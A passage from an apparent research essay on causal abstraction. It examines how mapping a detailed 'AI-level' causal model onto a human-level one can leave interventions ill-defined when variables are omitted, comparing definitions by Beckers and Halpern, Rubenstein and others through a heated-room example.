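The two theorems narrow down where the failure can come from. Suppose that every mapped variable has an exact counterpart in the AI-level model, that C is the only unmapped variable, and that ω deletes any mention of X_C. A human-level intervention can then be ill-defined only if all of the following are true:

1. Two allowed interventions, i and i′, count as the same human-level intervention.
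2. They leave the unmapped variable with different values in at least some background conditions that can occur.
3. The unmapped variable affects a mapped variable along a path that the two interventions do not block.

The interventions i and i′ set the same mapped variables to the same values, so they can differ only in what they do to X_C. If X_C has the same value after both, every other equation has the same inputs and therefore the same outputs. If X_C differs but has no open path to a mapped variable, the difference does not affect any mapped variable. Theorem 9 describes models in which the third condition cannot hold, and Theorem 10 describes models in which the second cannot.

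An intervention blocks a path by setting a variable on it. Suppose each appliance came with a pill that made the occupants well regardless of what they breathed. All three implementations would then count as do(T = warm, W = well) and have the same result, although the burner would still foul the air.

The second condition compares the two interventions with each other, so both may change the air from what it was before. If warmth encouraged mould, every way of warming the room might make foul air more likely. As long as each appliance raised the risk equally, do(T = warm) would still have a single result, and the human-level model could treat the mould as part of the effect of warmth.

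The conditions can all hold without causing a failure. If foul air harmed people only in cold rooms, the burner and the ventilated heat pump would both leave the occupants well. Foul air can also affect people in two ways that cancel out. Finding out whether do(T = warm) is ill-defined therefore requires comparing the results of different ways of warming the room.

### Two ways an intervention can change the omitted variable

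The burner directly sets the omitted variable as well as the one the person asked to set, and anyone who can read the AI-level model can see this.

Jørgensen and colleagues use a dialogue between two researchers to illustrate how people usually deal with such an intervention. Sofia believes that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will not change the distribution of A. Omar reports that he set B to 5 and that A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have set A as well. She can say this because they both measure A, whereas the person in the heated room has no measurement of the air.

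An intervention can also change the omitted variable without setting it. Suppose that X_T is now a temperature in degrees, that the person calls anything above 20 degrees "warm", and that fresh paint in the room gives off harmful fumes above 25. The equation for the air becomes

X_C = foul if X_T > 25; otherwise X_C = U_C

The interventions do(X_T = 21) and do(X_T = 27) each set only the temperature, and both count as do(T = warm). The occupants are well with probability 0.9 after the first and 0 after the second. The state map merges several detailed states into the single value "warm", and the air depends on which of them is set.

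This second case is harder to repair. Adding C to the map separates the burner from the heat pump, but heating the painted room to 27 degrees still counts as do(T = warm), since it sets nothing else. The intervention remains ill-defined because 21 and 27 degrees lead to different air as well as different health. To fix this, the person has to set the air too, distinguish between degrees of warmth, or forbid the higher temperatures. A rule that an intervention may set only the counterpart of the variable the person named would exclude the burner but allow 27 degrees.

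*Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that if each coarse variable summarises its own group of detailed variables, the map can always be built in three steps: dropping some variables, combining others into groups, and merging some of the values. The second step loses no information, because a group's value includes the value of every member. The burner problem comes from the first step, and the painted room problem comes from the first and third together.

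Merging values can break a map even if nobody drops a variable. In an example from *Causal Abstraction*, X is 0 or 1 and Y = X + 2. If we merge both values of X into "true", we can't calculate from the coarse model whether Y is 2 or 3. Total cholesterol fails in the same way. But some merges are harmless. The paper also describes the philosopher Stephen Yablo's bird, which has learned to peck at anything red. A model that predicts whether the bird pecks can merge crimson and scarlet.

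Rubenstein and colleagues give an exact rule for averages in linear systems. If people set all the causes at once, the average cause has a definite effect on the average outcome, provided one unit of each cause adds the same total amount to the outcomes. Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, regard unequal effects as the normal case. If one unit of X₁ adds 1 to the total outcome and one unit of X₂ adds 3, setting X₁ + X₂ to 10 can add anything from 10 to 30, even if neither cause can be negative. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) avoids the problem by grouping detailed states according to what they cause and using these groups as the values of the coarse variable. For instance, an intervention that produces a certain brain rhythm need not determine when each neuron fires, as long as the remaining differences in timing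 don't affect the outcome.

### Noise, confounding and differences that nobody can name

A change of appliance alters the rate of illness, which noise does not do however often one repeats the experiment. People can mistake the failure for noise because it also makes results vary.

*Confounding* is a different problem. It occurs when something affects both a supposed cause and its effect, so that observing the cause is a misleading guide to what setting it would do. Suppose an old stove sometimes heats the room and often fouls the air when it does. The room is warm and foul with probability 0.2, warm and clean with probability 0.3, and cold and clean with probability 0.5. In the warm spells the occupants are well 60 per cent of the time (0.3 out of 0.5). If a heat pump warms the room regardless of the stove and leaves the air as it would have been, they are well 80 per cent of the time. Relying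 on observation would therefore give the wrong answer, but an experiment with the heat pump would give the correct one. In the original heated room, do(T = warm) is ill-defined even though there is no confounding, since the warm spells and the heat pump both give 0.9.

The two problems are harder to tell apart when only the coarse variables are observed. Zhu and colleagues describe two identical shops that each sell two products and want to know how total revenue depends on the total number of sales. Suppose the products sell for 10 and 2, and their sales vary independently and by the same amount. In past records, each extra sale goes with 6 more in revenue on average. Shop A changes its total while keeping the mix of products that usually goes with that total, and also finds 6 more per extra sale. Shop B changes its total by advertising only the cheaper product, and finds 2. Shop B's result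 contradicts the records, so its owner concludes that something must be confounding sales and revenue, even though nothing confounds them in the detailed model.

Shop A's method agrees with the records by design. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) objects to defining an intervention on a total this way, arguing that waiting until the usual mix produces the desired total "mistakes a sampling technique for an experimental intervention". People often want causal estimates because they plan to do something unusual. The objection is fair for Shop B, whose owner can choose what to advertise.

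An intervention can be ill-defined whether or not anyone has a word for the difference between its implementations. Suppose two heat pumps vibrate differently, one of the vibrations makes people ill, and the person has no concept for it. Formally this is the same failure as the burner's. One can tell the cases apart by adding all of the person's concepts to the map and holding the new ones fixed. With the air held clean, the burner and the heat pump have the same effect, and so do 21 and 27 degrees in the painted room. The two vibrating pumps still have different effects whatever the person holds fixed, so adding more of the person's concepts to the map cannot help.

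### How a convenient distribution hides the fault

Exact transformation compares probability distributions, so whether it holds depends on how likely each background condition is. If we remove the burner from the list and assume the flue never leaks, the air is always clean when nobody interferes with it. The heat pump and the heat pump with ventilation then both leave the occupants well with probability 1, and the human-level model "the occupants are well if and only if the room is warm" is an exact transformation. If the flue has any chance of leaking, the model is no longer an exact transformation, even though its equations haven't changed.

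Beckers and Halpern show that two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. They allow only the empty intervention, ∅, in each model and give a single background condition in each probability 1, so only one state ever occurs in each. The distributions then match in either direction if the state map sends every state of one model to the one state that occurs in the other.

### Uniform transformation

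To remedy this, Beckers and Halpern separate the equations from the probabilities. A human-level model is a *uniform transformation* of an AI-level model under τ and ω if, for every probability distribution over the AI-level background conditions, there is a distribution over the human-level ones that makes the transformation exact. The human-level equations must stay the same across all these distributions.

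The leak-proof room fails this test because one of the distributions we must consider assigns foul air a probability of 0.1. Under that distribution, the heat pump gives 0.9 and the ventilated heat pump gives 1.

Beckers and Halpern also prove that one can carry out the test without any probabilities. A transformation is uniform exactly when one can match each AI-level background condition with a human-level one so that, after every allowed intervention, the two models end up in corresponding states. In one direction the proof gives a single background condition probability 1, which turns a claim about distributions into a claim about that one case. For the two remaining appliances, the cases are these:

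| Air if nobody interferes | After the heat pump | After the heat pump with ventilation |
|---|---|---|
| clean | warm, well | warm, well |
| foul | warm, unwell | warm, well |

The second row is enough to show that the transformation is not uniform. It contains two results, but do(T = warm) has only one result under any human-level background condition we could match with foul air.

Uniform transformation resembles treatment-variation irrelevance in epidemiology, because implementations must agree in every background condition, just as versions of a treatment must agree for every person. Both conditions are stricter than requiring equal averages. Suppose that one heater dries the air and another humidifies it, and that half of all households become unwell in dry air and the other half in humid air. Each heater leaves 50 per cent of households well, so the person's model can be an exact transformation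 with no ill-defined intervention, even though the heaters harm different households. If 60 per cent were sensitive to dry air and 40 per cent to humid air, the first heater would leave 40 per cent well and the second 60 per cent. Uniform transformation rules out the person's model in both cases.

It does not, however, restrict the choice of ω. Suppose that someone brings back the burner and relabels two of the appliances:

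| Implementation | Human-level intervention under the new ω |
|---|---|
| Heat pump | do(T = warm) |
| Heat pump with ventilation | do(T = warm, W = well) |
| Unvented burner | do(T = warm, W = unwell) |

With the human-level equations from Theorem 10, this is a uniform transformation. The new ω preserves the order, every intervention on the human-level list has an implementation, and the results match under all background conditions. Since Rubenstein and colleagues require only that some ω exists, the heated room passes their test. *Causal Abstraction* defines exact transformation for a given pair of maps and treats this difference as inessential, but here it determines whether the room passes.

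The relabelling describes ventilation as a direct cure, although ventilation improves people's health only by cleaning the air. The relabelling works because its labels come from the results, much as Sofia decided what Omar had done by looking at his data. Beckers and Halpern give an even simpler example with two models, one in which X₁ causes X₂ and another in which the two are unrelated. In the first model, people can set X₁. In the second, they can only set both variables to the same value. If setting X₁ in the first counts as setting both in the second, each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though X₁ affects X₂ only in the first.

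## Why strong abstraction requires omitted variables to have no effect

The relabelled appliances passed the test for uniform transformation because ω could label each appliance by its results. Beckers and Halpern's stricter definitions remove this freedom by having the state map τ determine what each AI-level intervention counts as. In the strictest ones, nobody can shorten the list of interventions either. A map can then leave out a variable only if that variable has no effect on the variables the map keeps.

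### Letting the state map choose the labels

An intervention fixes some variables and does not fix the others. For example, do(X_T = warm) is compatible with four AI-level states, since the air can be clean or foul and the occupants well or unwell. The state map maps these four states to two human-level states, "warm, well" and "warm, unwell". These are exactly the states compatible with do(T = warm), so do(X_T = warm) counts as do(T = warm).

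In general, let Rst(i) be the set of all states that agree with the values that intervention i sets, and let τ(Rst(i)) be the set of human-level states that τ returns for them. Beckers and Halpern define

ω_τ(i) = j if τ(Rst(i)) = Rst(j).

At most one j can satisfy this. If none does, i has no translation and ω_τ(i) is undefined.

The structural equations play no part in this definition. Rst(do(X_T = warm)) includes a warm room with foul air and healthy occupants, although the equations never produce one. An intervention's results therefore can't influence its label. In the heated room, the labels are these:

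| AI-level intervention | Human-level states left open | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | all four | ∅ |
| do(X_T = warm), the heat pump | "warm, well" and "warm, unwell" | do(T = warm) |
| do(X_T = warm, X_C = clean), the heat pump with ventilation | "warm, well" and "warm, unwell" | do(T = warm) |
| do(X_T = warm, X_C = foul), the burner | "warm, well" and "warm, unwell" | do(T = warm) |
| do(X_T = warm, X_W = well) | "warm, well" | do(T = warm, W = well) |
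| do(X_C = foul) | all four | ∅ |

The three appliances have their original labels again. Ventilation no longer counts as do(T = warm, W = well), because it leaves "warm, unwell" possible. Unfortunately, fouling the air counts as doing nothing, as the last row shows.

The same rule applies to voter number 3 in the referendum. If that voter has to vote yes, the total for the group of 33 can be anything from 1 to 33, but not 0. An intervention on the group totals either fixes this total or leaves all 34 values open, so fixing all 33 votes has a translation but fixing a single vote does not.

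### From abstraction to strong abstraction

Let M(u, i) be the state that the AI-level model reaches under background condition u after intervention i, and let H(u′, j) be the corresponding state of the human-level model. The human-level model is a *τ-abstraction* of the AI-level model if

- τ is surjective, so every human-level state comes from at least one AI-level state;
- the human-level list of allowed interventions consists of the translations under ω_τ of those on the AI-level list; and
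- one can match each AI-level background condition u with a human-level one u′, leaving none of the human-level ones unmatched, so that τ(M(u, i)) = H(u′, ω_τ(i)) for every allowed i.

The third condition is the probability-free test for uniform transformation, with ω_τ in place of a freely chosen ω. The first condition excludes human-level models with invented parts. Beckers and Halpern illustrate this by copying a model and adding a switch that is always on. If the switch were off, the other variables would behave in some arbitrary way. The copy is still a uniform transformation of the original, because no allowed intervention turns the switch off. But it is not a τ-abstraction, because no state of the original corresponds to "off".

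The human-level model from Theorem 10 is a τ-abstraction if the heat pump is the only appliance on the list, but not if we add ventilation. Whether the model qualifies still depends on which interventions someone chose to list.

*Strong abstraction* removes this dependence by using the longest possible lists of interventions. The two models must agree on every AI-level intervention that ω_τ can translate, and the translations must include every possible human-level intervention.

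A map can miss some human-level interventions for reasons unrelated to omitted variables. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 by 100 pixels and a coarse model that records only how many pixels are black in the upper half and how many in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so fixing the upper count also restricts the left one. "Set the upper count to 3,000" therefore has no implementation. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) mentions the ideal gas law, where it is unclear what changing the temperature while keeping pressure and volume constant would mean.

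In most practical cases, each human-level variable summarises its own group of AI-level variables, and the groups don't overlap. Beckers and Halpern call a strong abstraction with a map of this form *constructive*. Their definition also allows one leftover group, for variables that are "marginalized away", but its other requirements severely limit which variables can be in that group. In the heated room, {X_T} and {X_W} are the groups for T and W, and {X_C} is the leftover group.

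### Deriving the requirement

Suppose τ ignores an AI-level variable Z, meaning that changing Z alone never changes the human-level state that τ returns. The following steps show that if the human-level model is a strong abstraction, Z cannot affect the mapped variables.

1. Take any human-level state. Since τ is surjective, it comes from some AI-level state. Change the value of Z in that AI-level state to z. The result still maps to the same human-level state, and it belongs to Rst(do(Z = z)).
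2. Setting Z to z therefore leaves every human-level state open, so ω_τ(do(Z = z)) = ∅.
3. Since do(Z = z) has a translation, the two models must agree on it: τ(M(u, do(Z = z))) = H(u′, ∅).
4. They must also agree when nobody intervenes: τ(M(u, ∅)) = H(u′, ∅).
5. The right-hand sides are the same, so τ(M(u, do(Z = z))) = τ(M(u, ∅)) for every background condition u and every value z.

The argument also works when someone sets Z together with other variables. If i counts as j and does not set Z, then i combined with do(Z = z) also counts as j, because τ does not depend on Z. The two interventions must therefore have the same effect on the mapped variables.

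The heated room shows how much this adds to the comparison. An intervention leaves each of the three AI-level variables alone or sets it to one of its two values, so there are 27 interventions, and all of them have translations. Each of the nine human-level interventions has three implementations, which differ only in whether they leave the air alone, make it clean or make it foul. The table gives the probability that the occupants are well.

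| Human-level intervention | Air left alone | Air set to clean | Air set to foul |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 |
| do(T = warm) | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| do(T = cold) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| any of the six that set W | as set | as set | as set |

Seven of the nine interventions are well-defined. The other two, do(T = warm) and ∅, are not, and either is enough to rule out strong abstraction. The ∅ case is stranger, because fouling the air counts as doing nothing even though it lowers the occupants' chance of being well from 0.45 to 0.

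When every mapped variable has an exact counterpart in the AI-level model, strong abstraction requires that no mapped variable's structural equation depend on an omitted variable. Suppose we set all the omitted variables and every mapped variable except W. W's equation then determines the only remaining value, which must be the same whatever values we gave the omitted variables, so the equation cannot depend on them. The same argument applies to every other mapped variable. The condition is also sufficient for strong abstraction, because the human-level model can copy the mapped variables' equations.

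In an acyclic model, this means that we may drop exactly the variables that Theorem 9 allows us to drop, one childless variable after another. The energy bill can go, but the air cannot. (If the map summarises groups of variables, an omitted variable may still change details within a group, provided the summary stays the same.)

The derivation uses only the fact that τ does not depend on Z, so it applies to every strong abstraction, constructive or not. Beckers and Halpern conjecture that, apart from minor technical exceptions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents strong abstractions that are not constructive. Wentworth, in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, also doubts the conjecture. His first counterexample, a fluid as an abstraction of colliding particles, is not a τ-abstraction. In his second, a variable σ shuffles the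 order of the other variables, and the coarse model contains them in unshuffled order. Every coarse variable then depends on σ, so the detailed variables don't divide into separate groups. τ uses σ to undo the shuffling, so σ is not an omitted variable.

### An ordinary mediator

The requirement rules out one of the most common simplifications in causal modelling, which is to leave out an intermediate step. Suppose that the only way the room ever becomes warm is by a smoky fire:

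- X_T = U_T
- X_C = foul if X_T = warm; otherwise X_C = clean
- X_W = unwell if X_C = foul; otherwise X_W = well

Temperature now affects health only through the air, which makes the air a *mediator*. A person who leaves it out can use two equations:

- T = U_T
- W = unwell if T = warm; otherwise W = well

This human-level model correctly predicts the result of every intervention on the temperature, the occupants' health, or both. By Theorem 10, it is an exact transformation as long as nobody intervenes on the air.

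The human-level model is not a strong abstraction. Suppose the fire is burning and someone cleans the air with a filter, do(X_C = clean). The occupants are now well, whereas without the filter they would have been unwell. Since ω_τ maps do(X_C = clean) to ∅, the empty intervention, the human-level model would have to make the occupants of a warm room both well and unwell when no one has intervened.

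Changing the human-level equations can't remove the contradiction, because it is between two results of the AI-level model. A perfectly reliable link from warmth to foul air doesn't help either. The map would be a strong abstraction only if the occupants' health were independent of the air once the temperature is fixed, and then the air would not be a mediator. A model of smoking and cancer that leaves out tar has the same problem, even if nobody knows how to remove tar from a lung.

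### Whether Rubenstein and colleagues' examples qualify

Beckers and Halpern nevertheless say that all three applications that Rubenstein and colleagues discuss are constructive abstractions. These applications are dropping variables, averaging groups of variables, and replacing a process that changes over time with a model of its equilibrium. Rubenstein and colleagues warn that their transformations would stop being exact if the detailed models allowed more interventions. This warning is hard to reconcile with Beckers and Halpern's claim, because strong abstraction adds every intervention that τ can translate.

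Dropping a childless variable gives a constructive abstraction, but dropping a variable merely because nobody intervenes on it generally does not, as in the smoky fire example.

Averaging also fails if the definition is applied literally, even though no variable is left out. Suppose the coarse model records the average of two quantities, X₁ and X₂, each of which can be any real number. Setting X₁ to 5 still leaves every average possible, because X₂ could be anything, so by the definition of ω_τ it counts as doing nothing. But if X₁ would have been 3 and X₂ is 1, it raises the average from 2 to 3. Beckers and Halpern say that in this example ω_τ is defined only for interventions that set whole groups. That would be true of votes, because fixing one vote rules out some totals, but it isn't true of unbounded quantities.

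The equilibrium example comes closer to meeting this requirement. In the linear processes that Rubenstein and colleagues consider, disturbances die out. Setting a variable at a single moment counts as doing nothing, and it does leave the equilibrium unchanged. But if someone sets the variable to 3 at every second step and lets it follow its own equation in between, it will usually jump back and forth forever, so there is no equilibrium for τ to return.

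Beckers and Halpern's remark is correct if one keeps the original lists of interventions. Each example is then a τ-abstraction whose map has the constructive form, but the examples generally do not satisfy the "strong" part of the definition.

### How later definitions treat omitted variables

Later papers use the name "constructive abstraction" both for definitions that include interventions on omitted variables and for definitions that do not. Beckers and colleagues keep the strict version, which includes them. Their definition again has a leftover group, and the AI-level list must contain every intervention that ω_τ can translate. They allow a model to be approximately right, but they measure its error by the worst case over all listed interventions and background conditions. If a wrong prediction about the occupants' health counts as an error of 1, every human-level model of the heated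 room has an error of at least 1, because a single prediction for do(T = warm) must be wrong about either the ventilated heat pump or the burner.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which brings these definitions to the study of neural networks, restates strong abstraction with the same full list.

*Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) sets an even stricter requirement for *soft interventions*, which replace a variable's equation with another equation instead of a fixed value. Two such replacements can agree in every state that a model reaches and differ only in states that it never reaches, so we cannot always tell from the results which human-level intervention has taken place. To remove this ambiguity, the paper requires the equations of the two models to agree in every conceivable state, including those that never occur.

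Their constructive definition also lets the map omit some of the detailed variables, and an intervention on only omitted variables counts as ∅. But an omitted variable can no longer be a direct cause of a mapped one, even if nobody ever intervenes on it. In the room where the heat pump is the only appliance, the AI-level equation for health gives "well" for warmth with clean air and "unwell" for warmth with foul air. The map does not distinguish these two inputs, so no human-level equation can agree with both. This room is a τ-abstraction but not a soft one, which makes it a counterexample to Massidda and colleagues' statement that the two notions coincide whenever all interventions set variables to fixed values. The statement holds only if the list of interventions is long enough.

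Other definitions drop the requirement. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) requires the coarse model to allow every possible intervention, but the detailed model's list of allowed interventions need not be the longest possible. The smoky fire then meets this definition if the list contains all interventions on temperature and health and none on the air. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) lets the groups cover only some of the detailed variables. It proves that if a coarse model agrees with the detailed one on all counterfactual questions about those groups, it is equivalent to a constructive abstraction. The human-level model from Theorem 10 answers every counterfactual question about T and W correctly, so for a map like the one in the heated room, this result can hold only if the list excludes interventions on the omitted variables.

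*Causal Abstraction* explicitly excludes these interventions. An AI-level intervention has a translation only if it sets one or more whole groups and nothing in the leftover group. Fouling the air, which would otherwise count as doing nothing, therefore has no human-level counterpart, and neither do the burner and the ventilated heat pump.

The paper's own example drops a mediator. A small network computes the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, using three intermediate variables:

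- Y₁ = x₁ − x₂, or 0 if that is negative
- Y₂ = x₂ − x₁, or 0 if that is negative
- Y₃ = x₁ + x₂

The output is half the sum of the three intermediate values. For the inputs 3 and 5, those values are 0, 2 and 8, so the output is 5. The paper then removes Y₃ by writing x₁ + x₂ directly into the equation for the output. The result is a constructive abstraction by the paper's definition but not by Beckers and Halpern's. Under their definition, setting Y₃ to 0 would count as doing nothing, yet it changes the output from 5 to 1.

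Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, reach a similar position by reversing the direction of translation. They start from each human-level intervention and identify the group of AI-level variables to set to carry it out. To set T, for example, one sets X_T. No human-level intervention translates to an intervention on the air alone, so they never need to say which human-level intervention corresponds to fouling the air. They argue that this direction is more fundamental, although most papers present abstraction the other way round.

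They also define a stronger version, in which each causal mechanism of the coarse model must correspond to an arrangement of detailed mechanisms. The smoky fire fits this version because the human-level mechanism from warmth to illness consists of the mechanism from warmth to foul air followed by the one from foul air to illness.

### Is the strict requirement reasonable?

The best reason to require that omitted variables have no effect is that it stops people from making a bad map look good by choosing which interventions to test. As Beckers and Halpern point out, a short list of interventions puts few constraints on the human-level model. Someone who tests a map only with heat pumps will approve it without learning whether it works for burners. Strong abstraction depends only on the two sets of equations and on τ, so a map that passes stays reliable when someone invents a new appliance.

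Under the looser definitions, whether a state map passes can also depend on how we group a variable that the map ignores. Suppose we use the definition in *Causal Abstraction* and move the air from the leftover group to the group for T, so that the groups are {X_T, X_C} and {X_W}. T still depends only on the thermal state, so τ returns exactly what it did before. But setting T now means setting its whole group, including the air. "Warm with clean air" and "warm with foul air" both count as do(T = warm), and the map now fails. Under strong abstraction, it fails with either grouping.

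However, the requirement rejects nearly every partial map that anyone would want. A map that keeps a variable must also keep all of that variable's direct causes in the AI-level model, all of their causes, and so on. Christiano and colleagues' translator for diamonds would meet the requirement only if nothing else in the AI's model affected where the diamonds were. Beckers and Halpern admit that the conditions for strong abstraction are sometimes "too much to ask", and they give examples of useful coarse models that fail them, such as a model of an object's energy. After his fluid example failed, Wentworth concluded that even τ-abstraction applies much more narrowly than he had first thought. Beckers and colleagues add that people often use an abstraction in order to ignore rare cases. For example, someone who sets a room to 70°F isn't considering ways to do it that superheat one corner and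 freeze the rest.

It is also odd to classify fouling the air as doing nothing. ω_τ gives no translation for fixing a single vote, because that intervention doesn't correspond to anything in the coarse model, and one could say the same of an intervention on the air. The label ∅ depends only on which human-level states remain possible, and fouling the air leaves all of them possible while making some much less likely. This objection has less force against the burner, which does make the room warm. Someone who asked for warmth would have reason to complain if the map met a definition because the burner was treated as having no translation.

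Strong abstraction also leaves the modeller some choice. It covers interventions only on the variables inside the AI-level model, not on background variables. If the modeller turns the air into a background variable, by the same substitution as in Theorem 10, no intervention can set it. The human-level model from Theorem 10 is then a strong abstraction, although the room hasn't changed. This substitution is legitimate if nothing can change the air, but not if the AI-level model has to represent the burner, which works by setting X_C.

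## Restoring consistency by restricting the allowed interventions

One can also leave the AI-level model as it is and shorten the list of allowed interventions. Deleting enough implementations of an ill-defined intervention always makes it well-defined. Strong abstraction forbids this, but exact transformation, uniform transformation and τ-abstraction all permit it. There are several ways to choose which implementations to delete, and in the heated room example they give different answers about what happens when someone makes the room warm.

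### Leaving the omitted variable alone

The simplest procedure is to delete every intervention that sets an unmapped variable. In the heated room, this removes the burner and the heat pump with ventilation, which both set X_C. The plain heat pump and the null intervention remain. Theorem 10 then gives a human-level model, in which do(T = warm) leaves the occupants well with probability 0.9.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* builds this rule into its definitions. In one example, patients take a cancer drug in two doses, a month apart. The coarse model records only whether a patient took both doses and whether the patient recovered. It leaves out wealth, although wealthier patients are more likely to take both doses. According to the paper's equations, 34 per cent of patients complete the treatment if nobody interferes. This would rise to 64 per cent if every patient were made wealthy and fall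 to 4 per cent if every patient were made poor. If these changes counted as doing nothing, the coarse model would have to give three different percentages for the same situation. The paper avoids this by giving coarse-model counterparts only to interventions on variables that the map keeps. Making everyone take both doses has a counterpart, in which 50 per cent of patients recover, but making everyone wealthy does not.

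The procedure doesn't help in the painted room, because heating it to 27 degrees sets only X_T and so is still allowed. Deleting every intervention that changes the air by any route would rule out too much in the room with the smoky fire. Warmth always fouls the air there, so this would delete every way of warming the room, even though do(T = warm) has a definite result.

### Setting the omitted variable to a default

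Another procedure is to choose a default value for the omitted variable and keep only the interventions that set it to that value. Beckers and Halpern do this in an example with three binary variables, X₁, X₂ and X₃, that don't affect one another. We can picture X₁ and X₂ as the switches of two lamps and X₃ as a master switch that lights both. The coarse model has one variable for each lamp, and the state map is

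τ(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ or x₃, x₂ or x₃).

No coarse variable represents the master switch. Turning it off leaves every combination of lit and dark lamps possible, so ω_τ maps do(X₃ = 0) to the null intervention. Suppose that without intervention each switch is independently off with probability 0.5. Both lamps are then dark with probability 0.125, but turning off the master switch raises this to 0.25. No coarse model can match both probabilities under the null intervention.

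Beckers and Halpern therefore allow only interventions that include X₃ = 0. Each lamp then follows its own switch. One can light each lamp, darken it or leave it alone, so there are nine interventions on the two lamps, and each now has exactly one implementation. The null intervention is no longer allowed, because it would let the master switch be on. It is replaced by the intervention that only turns off the master switch.

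(The default also makes it possible to darken a single lamp. With the master switch free, turning off the first lamp's own switch excludes only the state in which that lamp is lit and the other is dark, and no intervention on the lamps excludes just that state. Beckers and Halpern mention only the case in which someone turns off both lamps' switches as having no translation, but turning off either one alone has none either.)

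Suppose the default in the heated room is clean air. The heat pump with ventilation is then the only allowed appliance, and do(T = warm) leaves the occupants well with probability 1. Restricting the interventions this way also restores consistency in the painted room.

The null intervention must be excluded here too, although do(T = warm) now has only one implementation. In the untouched room, the temperature is warm and the air foul 5 per cent of the time, and the occupants are then unwell. In those cases, do(T = warm) sets T to the value it already has, which changes nothing in a human-level model, so the occupants must still be unwell. In any human-level model that correctly describes the untouched room, the probability that they are unwell after do(T = warm) is therefore at least 0.05. But the heat pump with ventilation leaves nobody unwell, because it also cleans the air in rooms that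 were already warm.

The same reasoning applies to the cases in which the untouched room is warm and the occupants are well. Together they give two bounds:

P(T = warm, W = well) ≤ P(W = well after do(T = warm)) ≤ 1 − P(T = warm, W = unwell)

The probabilities on the left and right describe the untouched room. Here these bounds are 0.45 and 0.95. Of the three appliances, only the plain heat pump, at 0.9, falls between them.

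Without the null intervention, the person can't use the human-level model to compare heating the room with doing nothing, or test the model against records of the untouched room. With clean air as the default, the occupants in the model are well whenever the room is warm, which is half the time if nobody sets the temperature, but in the untouched room they are well only 45 per cent of the time. The null intervention could be allowed if the flue never leaked.

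### Setting several variables together

Beckers and Halpern also describe an object with mass m, speed v and height h. The coarse model records only its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Setting only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, because the speed and height could have any values. It therefore counts as no intervention on the coarse model. But if the object has a mass of 1 kg, a speed of 1 m/s and a height of 1 m, raising the mass to 2 kg doubles both energies.

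Their solution is to allow only the null intervention and interventions that set mass, speed and height together. Many of these still count as the same human-level intervention. For example, a 1 kg object moving at 2 m/s at a height of 1 m has the same kinetic and potential energy as a 4 kg object moving at 1 m/s at a height of 25 cm. This is harmless because the intervention fixes both energies, so the difference in mass cannot change either one.

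Under this restriction, we can no longer ask what happens if only the kinetic energy changes. Suppose we implemented that change by setting only the mass and the speed. An object of 1 kg at 2 m/s and one of 4 kg at 1 m/s both have a kinetic energy of 2 joules, but at a height of 1 m the lighter object has a potential energy of 9.81 joules and the heavier one 39.24. Setting the kinetic energy to 2 joules is therefore ill-defined, because it doesn't determine the potential energy.

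An example from Jørgensen and colleagues shows how people can misread an intervention that sets two variables together. We can picture the example as a dial with four positions, which a coarse model describes with two independent binary variables. Turning the dial to a chosen position always sets both variables. The coarse model is a τ-abstraction, but someone who wants the second variable to be 0 and sees that it is 0 might think the turn set only that variable. They would then expect the first variable to vary as usual, although the turn has fixed it.

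Joint settings are useless in the heated room. An intervention that sets the temperature, the air and the occupants' health has a definite result only because it sets that result directly, and none of the appliances does this.

Setting several variables jointly also doesn't remove the ambiguity when a variable that the person cares about can still vary. *Neural Causal Abstractions* combines the grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish into one variable, calories, equal to 4C + 9F + 4P. Setting the carbohydrate alone doesn't fix the calories, so an intervention on calories has to set all three amounts. But 5 grams of carbohydrate alone and 5 grams of protein alone each come to 20 calories. If they affect body weight differently, "set the calories to 20" is ill-defined even though every implementation sets all three amounts.

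### Keeping one result for each intervention

A more general procedure sorts the implementations by their results:

1. List the implementations of each human-level intervention.
2. Use the AI-level model to calculate the distribution of the mapped variables after each one.
3. Put implementations that give the same distribution into one group.
4. Keep one group for each human-level intervention and delete the others.

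The allowed set cannot include any ill-defined intervention. A uniform transformation requires grouping implementations only if they agree in every background condition. In either case, one must still check that a human-level model exists, because the remaining results may conflict, as those of ventilation and the null intervention do.

In the heated room, each appliance forms its own group. This table compares the restrictions:

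| Restriction | Ways of warming the room that remain | Probability that the occupants are well | Can the null intervention stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention sets the air | heat pump | 0.9 | yes |
| Every intervention sets the air to clean | heat pump with ventilation | 1 | no |
| Every intervention sets the air to foul | burner | 0 | no |
| Keep one group of results | any one of the three | 0.9, 1 or 0 | only with the heat pump |

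### Restricting the map as well

Deleting interventions on omitted variables is not enough if the map also merges values that have different effects. *Neural Causal Abstractions* therefore requires the map to satisfy the *abstract invariance condition*. Under this condition, if two AI-level states have the same human-level description, putting each into the structural equations with the same background values must give outputs that also have the same human-level description.

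In the paper's version of the cholesterol example, the probability of heart disease is 0.9 if LDL is high and HDL is low, and 0.1 in the other three cases. Total cholesterol violates the condition because it merges "only LDL is high" with "only HDL is high". The paper keeps both interventions but changes the map from total cholesterol to LDL minus HDL. This map merges only "both low" and "both high", and the probability of heart disease is 0.1 in each.

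Whether this solution works depends on the probabilities. In Spirtes and Scheines's original example, the probability is 0.4 if both are low and 0.3 if both are high, so setting the difference to zero would also have an ambiguous effect.

Taken literally, the condition is too strict for a variable that the map drops entirely. In the heated room, "warm with clean air" and "warm with foul air" have the same human-level description but lead to different health outcomes. However, the paper's cancer drug example first replaces wealth with its structural equation. If we do the same with the air, the heated room meets the condition, and do(T = warm) again gives 0.9. Xia and Bareinboim use the same condition in their later work on lossy representations.

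### Consistency does not select the harmless restriction

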